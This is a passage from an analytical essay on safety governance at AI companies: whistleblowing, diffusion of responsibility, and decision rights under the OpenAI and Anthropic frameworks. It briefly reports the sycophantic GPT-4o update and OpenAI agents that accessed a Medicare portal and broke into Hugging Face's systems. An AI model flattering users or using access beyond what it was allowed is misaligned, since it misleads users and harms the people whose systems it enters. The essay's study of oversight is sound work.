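James Detert and Edmondson later interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company, and about half felt that speaking up was unsafe. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) they traced much of the silence to beliefs that people bring from earlier jobs or school. Many believe that a boss will take a suggestion as criticism, that nobody should speak without solid data or a solution, that going over the boss's head is disloyal, that one shouldn't embarrass a boss in public, and that speaking up harms careers. These beliefs helped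 predict silence even after accounting for how open people thought their current boss was.

This suggests that a friendly manager can't get people to speak up just by inviting them to. Rocha's unsent email closely fits the rule about going over the boss's head. The evidence is limited, though, because it relies on people's own accounts of their silence, and because many of the interviewees had held back ideas for improvement, which may be easier to keep quiet about than a danger.

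### The GPT-4o release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about what happened to a warning about the update.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back over those comments, but decided to launch it because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

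The testers had noticed something and told the people who could stop the release. Their warning failed because it rested on a feeling, and it was weighed against numbers. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery, so it couldn't measure what the testers had sensed, and the testers hadn't identified flattery as the problem. Similarly, Thiokol's engineers had to argue from incomplete data against managers who wanted proof.

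OpenAI could reasonably have delayed this release for a few days while somebody tried to find out why a few testers felt uneasy. That is easier to say in hindsight, and a company that stopped every release for this reason would release very little. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the evidence wasn't numerical and the other tests looked good.

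### The Medicare portal

A company also has to warn outsiders when a problem affects them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The table is based on the documents and emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), with two later steps from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

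| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June (18 June UTC) | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
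| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the access, and noticed it only because it was reviewing old agent activity after the Hugging Face incident in July. It then took four more weeks to tell Australia. The news took another nine days to get from a government inbox to the Prime Minister's office, so Australia was responsible for part of the delay, though the longest delays were at OpenAI.

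Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October and called the company's response "not good enough", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company's reasoning is much like an individual's belief that one shouldn't speak up without solid data. Australia had no second channel for learning of the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

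OpenAI also chose its recipient badly. Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff saw the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, would have been a better recipient. He met Sam Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny relays. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach weeks before. The public record doesn't settle whether the news hadn't reached Altman, which would be a failure of reporting inside OpenAI, or he knew and didn't raise it, which would be a failure of judgement at the top.

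Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties even when it had only partial information. The company told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. In November the Australian government said it would make such reports compulsory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome such a law, and acknowledged that until one passed, the decision to notify was theirs.

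### Formal channels and the law

Companies can let staff report concerns without going through their own managers. Anthropic has a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the reporting policy covers only breaches of the framework. Other misconduct and most violations of law come under separate policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote.

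In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations, according to the framework's update log (Anthropic, 2026). The informal route may be the more useful change. An employee who wonders whether a skipped test counts as a breach can ask without accusing anyone, and it is at this stage that many people decide a concern isn't worth raising.

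Under version 2.2 of the framework, from May 2025, the officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends, so the board depended largely on the officer's view of which cases were substantial. The officer also decided, with the chief executive, whether a model's safeguards were adequate, so a report questioning such a decision would go to one of the people who had made it. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors instead, which is valuable for this reason but less so if the director who receives the report is the chief executive or his sister. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also had to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly.

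California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires some of this. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. They must also send the reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter, which in effect lets a warning skip several layers of management. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive that report.

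SB 53 also forbids retaliation against staff who report to a superior, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. To be protected, staff need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that such laws didn't help them, because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

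The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude the reviewer who found the four conversations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither the GPT-4o update nor the Medicare access would obviously qualify.

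A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Connecticut has passed its own rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*.

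### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Three weeks earlier Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

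*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of both sides. The researchers had been warning that new model designs could make it harder to read a model's reasoning, which is one way to catch misbehaviour. This warning did reach people who could act on it. Balesni put his concerns in a proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He had also posted a similar proposal by an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in an internal channel that included the chief scientist.

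Meanwhile, OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on confidential information and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on the app Signal. They found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later. It said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said that Signal wasn't an approved tool, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

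All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from what he shared. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had let investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

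Wang says she was told she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, which makes its reason for dismissing Wang harder to understand.

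The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can legitimately try to stop leaks of its designs, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing what it found. Disappearing messages also make it harder to check what the researchers said. But a company that dismisses three of its most outspoken safety researchers on the same day, and by their account gives none of them a written explanation, should expect people to suspect retaliation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

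The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but Detert and Edmondson's findings make his claim plausible. Employees who already believe that speaking up harms careers have seen three people who spoke up lose their jobs, and they cannot examine the company's evidence. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

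SB 53 probably gives the three only limited protection. It could cover the warnings they gave their superiors, if those warnings met the law's test of danger, but it doesn't cover messages to outside researchers such as Greenblatt. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI's leadership told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. With a written rule, someone in Korbak's position would know which tools he may use, what he may share and whom to ask when he is unsure.

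## Why responsibility thins out when many people contribute

A product manager, an engineer and a safety team all had a chance to check how much the loosened chemistry filter would let through. People in their position may feel less responsible because others are involved. They may gain too little from careful work because everyone shares its benefits. Or each may do their own part properly, and the harm may come from how the parts fit together. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, though writers often treat them as one.

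### Bystanders

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the voices, which was a recording, began to sound like someone having an epileptic seizure. Each student believed that no one else, one other person or four other people were listening. Of those who thought they were alone, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, about two minutes in. Of those who thought there was one other listener, 62% did, and of those who thought there were four, 31% did. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students.

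Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought the students were caught between guilt at not helping and fear of making fools of themselves.

The victim needs only one person to help. If each of n listeners acts independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the rates above, that is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five, so adding four listeners did not make help more likely. It also made help slower. After 45 seconds, the chance that the victim had been helped was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. Likewise, a company that replaces one reviewer with five could pay for four more people and be no more likely to catch a problem, while taking longer to catch it.

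Many later studies found the same thing. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues reviewed them in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011) and concluded that people are less likely to help when others are present, although the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Presumably people look to others mainly when they aren't sure anything is wrong.

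Evidence from real public conflicts is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. The definition of help was broad enough to include a calming touch, and PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that some of the bystanders may have been drinking. The results also contradict Darley and Latané less than they seem to, because most individuals still did not help. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in.

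A release review only partly resembles the intercom experiment. Reviewers know each other, have days or weeks to act, and are paid to find faults. They can also ask what a colleague has already checked, which the students couldn't do. But four odd answers from a chatbot, unlike a seizure, may be nothing, and a reviewer who raises a false alarm risks more than embarrassment. The closest match is probably a review in which several teams separately receive the same long document, and each knows only that the others have it too. Showing each team what the others have read would make the review much less like the experiment.

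### Shared results

A reviewer who feels fully responsible may still have little to gain from checking carefully. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied free riding, which arises when team members share a result and nobody can see how much each contributed.

Suppose that each unit of effort adds one unit to the team's result, and that effort a places a burden of a²/2 on the person who makes it. A little more effort then adds a per unit to her burden and 1 per unit to the team's result, so the efficient level is a = 1. But if n members share the result equally, she receives only 1/n of what she adds, and she stops at a = 1/n. In a team of ten, each person supplies a tenth of the efficient effort. Together they produce one unit instead of ten, the same amount one person would produce alone if she kept the whole result.

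A team that divides its whole output among its members can't deter all of them from slacking, however it chooses the shares. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. If output falls slightly short, nobody knows who slacked, so the team has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each member. In a team of ten, for example, the cuts would have to total about ten times the shortfall. But if the members always divide the whole output, their total pay can fall only by the shortfall itself.

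A team can solve its free-riding problem by agreeing to give up money when its result falls short. It might pay each member a fixed sum if the result reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise, with an outside owner keeping the rest. Holmstrom suggested that this gives firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that the remedy doesn't generally work if members dislike risk, as most people do. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones.

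In a release review, the shared result is an AI model that doesn't cause harm. Everyone at the company benefits from it, so a reviewer who spends an extra weekend on tests receives only a tiny part of the benefit. But the economic model assumes that people care only about pay and effort, and many safety researchers took the job because they care about the result. It also assumes that individual effort is invisible. A company can make effort more visible by recording who tested what, but a careless review and a careful one may look identical when there is no fault to find.

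### Adding more reviewers

Adding reviewers can reduce the share of faults caught if each one checks less carefully because the others are there. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 90% of faults. If three reviewers each catch only 50% because they rely on one another, together they catch 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

After the attacks of September 2001 led to calls for many more guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards may not improve security. Guards may shirk because they count on each other. A single failure, such as a guard who works for the attackers, may defeat them all. People who feel well protected may also take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of these three hypotheses.

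Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends heavily on how fast people relax as guards are added. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried models in which each additional guard lowers it by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they act independently.

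| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

All three versions support adding a second guard. They differ on whether to add a sixth, and Bunn pointed out that no public data existed to decide between them. He found Sagan's version the least plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and presumably don't think them useless.

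Adding people can also make each person more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. Similarly, a lone reviewer who objects to a launch the whole company is waiting for may well give way sooner than three who object together.

Bunn recommended using mock attacks to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform. A company could similarly plant known faults in the material it sends for review and compare how many one reviewer finds with how many three find. Without those results, a second reviewer seems worth having, but a company shouldn't assume that a sixth makes a release safer.

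### Many hands

Even if every reviewer is conscientious, it may be hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to hold any of them responsible.

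Thompson preferred to ask what each individual contributed, and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Thompson rejected two easier answers: blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no way of knowing about the problem, and blaming the whole organisation, because that treats someone who objected in the same way as the person who overruled them.

If we apply Thompson's questions to the filter example, most of the responsibility falls on the product manager, some on the director who left the edge cases out of a summary, and little on the engineer. But none of them did anything as bad as giving dangerous information to a stranger, which is the possible result.

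In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a stranger problem that lawyers had already noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a company may release a model only if it passes the misuse tests and is adequately protected against theft. Three reviewers consider both conditions.

| | Passes the misuse tests? | Protection adequate? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
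| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each reviewer's are consistent. The company would release the model if it voted on each condition, but not if it voted directly on the release. List and Pettit proved more generally that no procedure can guarantee consistent collective answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives everyone equal weight and treats every question in the same way.

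If the company votes on the conditions and the release goes badly, B and C can both truthfully say they thought releasing the model was a mistake. A supported the release but had only one vote in three. A company can end up in this position without planning to, because it is natural to collect approvals for each condition and never ask the reviewers whether they would release the model.

If each reviewer independently approves each condition 80% of the time, this pattern appears in about one decision in ten. The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers who read the same evidence will tend to agree more often than that. Either way, the company can easily address the problem by also asking every reviewer for an overall judgement and settling in advance who decides if the answers conflict.

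### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe after mid-air refuelling. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He explained in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the danger went back to design choices and modifications from the 1960s onwards, and that leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone.

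The Ministry of Defence had a good chance to find the danger when it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before the accident. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The ministry's Nimrod project team gave the work to the manufacturer, BAE Systems, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. At least three organisations could therefore have noticed the fuel and the hot pipe.

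BAE handed over the finished safety case during a slide presentation. According to Haddon-Cave, 40% of the risks were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230. BAE didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left open, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, and representatives of the project team and QinetiQ were falsely reassured. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the ministry accepted BAE's work with little challenge. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, who knew the aircraft best, had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

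BAE had a contract to write the Nimrod's safety case and the project team had to approve it, so it would go too far to say that each party thought it was somebody else's job. But each organisation's involvement seems to have reassured the others, much as Sagan feared. They also all assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so their checks were less independent than they looked.

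Incentives inside the ministry made matters worse. The part that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior RAF officer told the review that by 2004, getting ahead meant being on top of your budget, where it had once meant being on top of airworthiness. The project team's leaders gave the safety case less attention than it needed, but this wasn't quite free riding in Holmstrom's sense, because they were working hard on the savings and reorganisations their superiors wanted.

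The review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, lists about twenty change programmes in those years, during which the RAF lost its Chief Engineer, full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. In 1998 that inspectorate had reviewed the Nimrod fleet and warned of low staffing and declining experience. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

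The ministry also removed a level of senior officers from the chain through which it delegated responsibility for airworthiness. The project team's leader, George Baber, told the review that he felt "abandoned" when the level above him disappeared. As at Google in 2001, removing a layer of managers took away help that the people below had relied on, but here those people were responsible for keeping old aircraft safe.

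Haddon-Cave still held individuals responsible. He gave three BAE managers primary responsibility for BAE's failings over the safety case, and criticised Baber and another officer on the project team. He also held two former heads of defence logistics responsible for the cuts and reorganisations. He wrote that the pressures on Baber and his colleague partly explained their failures but did not excuse them. An investigator with enough time and documents can therefore do what Thompson asked and judge each contribution separately. But this judgement came three years after the crew died. The government responded by creating a military aviation authority, and the armed forces later appointed "duty holders", named officers who answer personally for the safety of flying.

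Frontier AI companies are growing, whereas the ministry was shrinking, but they too reorganise repeatedly and have deadlines that compete with safety work. When a company abolishes a team, somebody has to reassign each of its duties. Otherwise a duty can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. A company can check for this fairly easily by listing the team's duties before closing it and asking the new owners to confirm that they have accepted them.

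### Responsibility for AI, and responsibility as a group

Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described three barriers to accountability besides many hands: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for what it does. A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and two colleagues argued in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning strengthens these barriers. A model's behaviour depends on the people who collected and labelled the data as well as on those who designed and trained it, and these people may work for different companies.

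Machine learning also gives people a new version of the excuse about bugs. Developers expect a model to make some mistakes, and they measure how many. If a filter is expected to miss 1% of dangerous requests, each failure can pass for one of those misses. The reviewer who found four bad answers would have to show that the rate had risen, which would take many more conversations. Neither paper measures how often these barriers prevent anyone from being held to account, so the barriers are more useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence about AI companies.

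It can be reasonable to hold a group responsible as a group, although both papers treat the spread of responsibility as a problem to overcome. Companies already face fines and damages under the law, even when no individual employee has been found guilty. List and Pettit defended this practice in their book *Group Agency* (2011), partly because a company's procedures can produce a harm for which no individual deserves much blame. If only individuals can be held responsible, nobody answers for such a harm, and the company has less reason to fix its procedures. Holmstrom's remedy also penalizes the whole group, which gives every member a reason to care about the result.

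Thompson's complaint about fairness still has force, because a penalty on the whole team falls equally on the person who objected. Such a penalty is easier to justify in a small team, whose members can see each other's work and speak up about it, than in a company of 5,000, where most people had no chance to influence the decision. In a company that grows fivefold in under two years, many of those who share the penalty may not have worked there when it made the mistake.

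Collective responsibility therefore suits the company's dealings with outsiders better than its internal management. People harmed by a model shouldn't have to work out which employee was at fault before the company compensates them. But fining the company doesn't establish whose job it was to check the filter, and the company has to settle that before it makes the next change.

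## Who may start, stop and release a model

Decision rights specify who in a company makes which decisions. Frontier AI companies have written many of these rights into their safety frameworks, some of which are quite precise about who advises and who approves. Their effect in practice depends on what the person who approves knows about the model.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, she does better to approve whatever he proposes, because a project she picked without that information would probably be worse.

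In their model, a superior and a subordinate separately investigate the same set of possible projects. The superior learns what each project would bring with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, so he in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e.

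Suppose e is 0.8. In a small company the chief executive follows the work closely and E is 0.6, so the subordinate in effect decides 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. As the company grows, she has more projects and less time for each, and E falls to 0.2. The subordinate now decides 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, twice as often as before, with no change to the rules or the organisation chart.

The real shift may be larger, because the subordinate's effort, e, doesn't stay fixed. In the model, he puts more effort into learning about projects when his superior is less likely to overrule him. Each extra unit of effort brings him an expected gain of (1 − E)b, where b is the value to him of his favourite project. If the effort itself reduces his payoff by be²/2, he chooses e = 1 − E. The same fall in E, from 0.6 to 0.2, then raises e from 0.4 to 0.8, and his share of the decisions quadruples from 16%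 to 64%.

Aghion and Tirole count the extra initiative as a benefit. Whether the superior loses overall depends on α, the fraction of her best possible profit that she gets from the subordinate's favourite project. Before any deduction for her own effort, she can expect a fraction E + (1 − E)eα of that profit. With e at 0.8, the fall in E lowers this from 0.89 to 0.78 if α is 0.9, but from 0.66 to 0.33 if α is 0.2. A chief executive who knows less about her researchers' work therefore loses much more on questions that divide them, such as how long a launch should wait for another safety test, than on questions where she wants what they want.

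According to Aghion and Tirole, subordinates also have more real authority when their superior has many people to supervise, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must all agree before intervening. All of these conditions are common in a fast-growing AI company.

A superior can also let her subordinate start without approval and keep the right to stop him later. Stopping him then does some harm, so she will do it only if it prevents more. Internal deployment often works this way. Once other teams depend on an early model, a risk that would have justified refusing permission at the start may not seem large enough to justify taking the model away.

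The model assumes that nothing happens if neither person is informed, which fits AI releases badly. Once a company has set a launch date, it releases the AI system unless somebody finds a reason to hold it back. In the example with e fixed at 0.8, the chance that neither person is informed rises from 8% to 16% as E falls. In those cases, the company would release a system that nobody had properly understood.

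### The GPT-4 test in India

A review body can't use its formal authority if it doesn't know there is a decision to make. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, on users in India before the board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose of the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and said the board had approved the tests only afterwards.

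According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval by chance, when an employee asked one of them about it in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

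Microsoft described the test as small, and nobody has shown that it did serious harm. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees at the time, so its size doesn't explain why the directors didn't know. One reason may be that the people who launched the test worked for Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no authority and Bing's staff had a product to prepare. Approving the test after it had begun was also a weaker check, because the joint board could no longer prevent it.

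### OpenAI's written rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper research, such as testing by outside experts. If the model needs safeguards, staff describe them in a second report. The group can then ask for more evidence, or it can recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

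The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone he designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

This arrangement is good for accountability because it leaves little doubt about who answers for a release, but it is less good at producing unwelcome advice. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so an adviser who objects too often may not be reappointed. Leadership also chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Under the framework, the group is also asked to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is reasonable unless a disruptive recommendation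 is the right one.

The group does make one decision itself, which is whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear. If it decides that the model does not, nobody has to write a Capabilities Report, and the chief executive and the board may never learn that there was a choice. The group may also have a good deal of real authority over releases, because a chief executive who has read only a summary will usually follow its advice. The group in turn depends on the staff who chose the tests and wrote the report.

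The framework covers releasing models in much more detail than training them. It gives the advisory group no general right to approve a training run before it starts. OpenAI may choose to assess a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but the framework doesn't describe a separate procedure for deciding whether to continue the run. Presumably leadership makes that decision too.

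OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI was rewriting the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. No successor seems to have appeared by mid-November, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists none among its items from 7 October to 9 November.

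OpenAI didn't break a rule here, because an expectation isn't a promise. But the April 2025 text has only one short passage on Critical models, written before the company had any. So OpenAI's managers had to make some of their hardest decisions about Astra under general rules, or under new ones that outsiders can't read.

Under a new practice that OpenAI has partly described, safety, security and research teams receive an alert when automated monitoring of a training run or test finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

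When a decision is urgent, there is rarely time to brief an executive, so the staff on duty would have had real authority even without the rule. The rule makes that authority formal and requires them to pause when in doubt. It would be stronger if one of the three teams made the final decision, because researchers who want to finish a run may be quicker than security staff to dismiss an alarm as false.

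### Stage reviews and the governance framework

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. This improves on the April 2025 framework, which covered internally deployed models only if they were agents that substantially advanced the frontier. A review before internal deployment makes it harder for a model to spread through the company without anyone deciding that it should.

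The wording on who takes part is weaker, though. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, whereas the group's duties under the April 2025 framework include reviewing every deployment within its scope. "May" could be loose drafting in a post for the general public, or it could mean that the group now sees only some cases. A model can go through many more reviews under the new process, so OpenAI has a practical reason to send the group only the difficult ones. If it does, whoever selects them has a good deal of power.

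OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written mainly for regulators, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. When it published the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The governance framework assigns legal duties to companies within the OpenAI group. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland for compliance in the EU, where the Irish company's board also oversees the risks. The governance framework refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for who makes the decisions. Some passages do not say who decides, such as the one stating that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved" for further development and internal use.

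It is more specific about changes to its own text. The advisory group, several senior officials and executive leadership can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days. The directors of the Irish company formally oversee decisions that people in California prepare and make, so they need good information from California to have any real authority over those decisions.

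### Anthropic's written rules

Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of that policy, the officer and the chief executive together made the final judgement on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead with a release, they had to send their decision and the underlying reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

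Requiring two signatures lets either person hold up a release. That is a stronger right than the one OpenAI gives its advisory group, at least on paper, but in practice it depends on whether the officer can refuse the chief executive and keep the job. Sending the papers to the board before the release also gave directors a chance to intervene while that was still easy.

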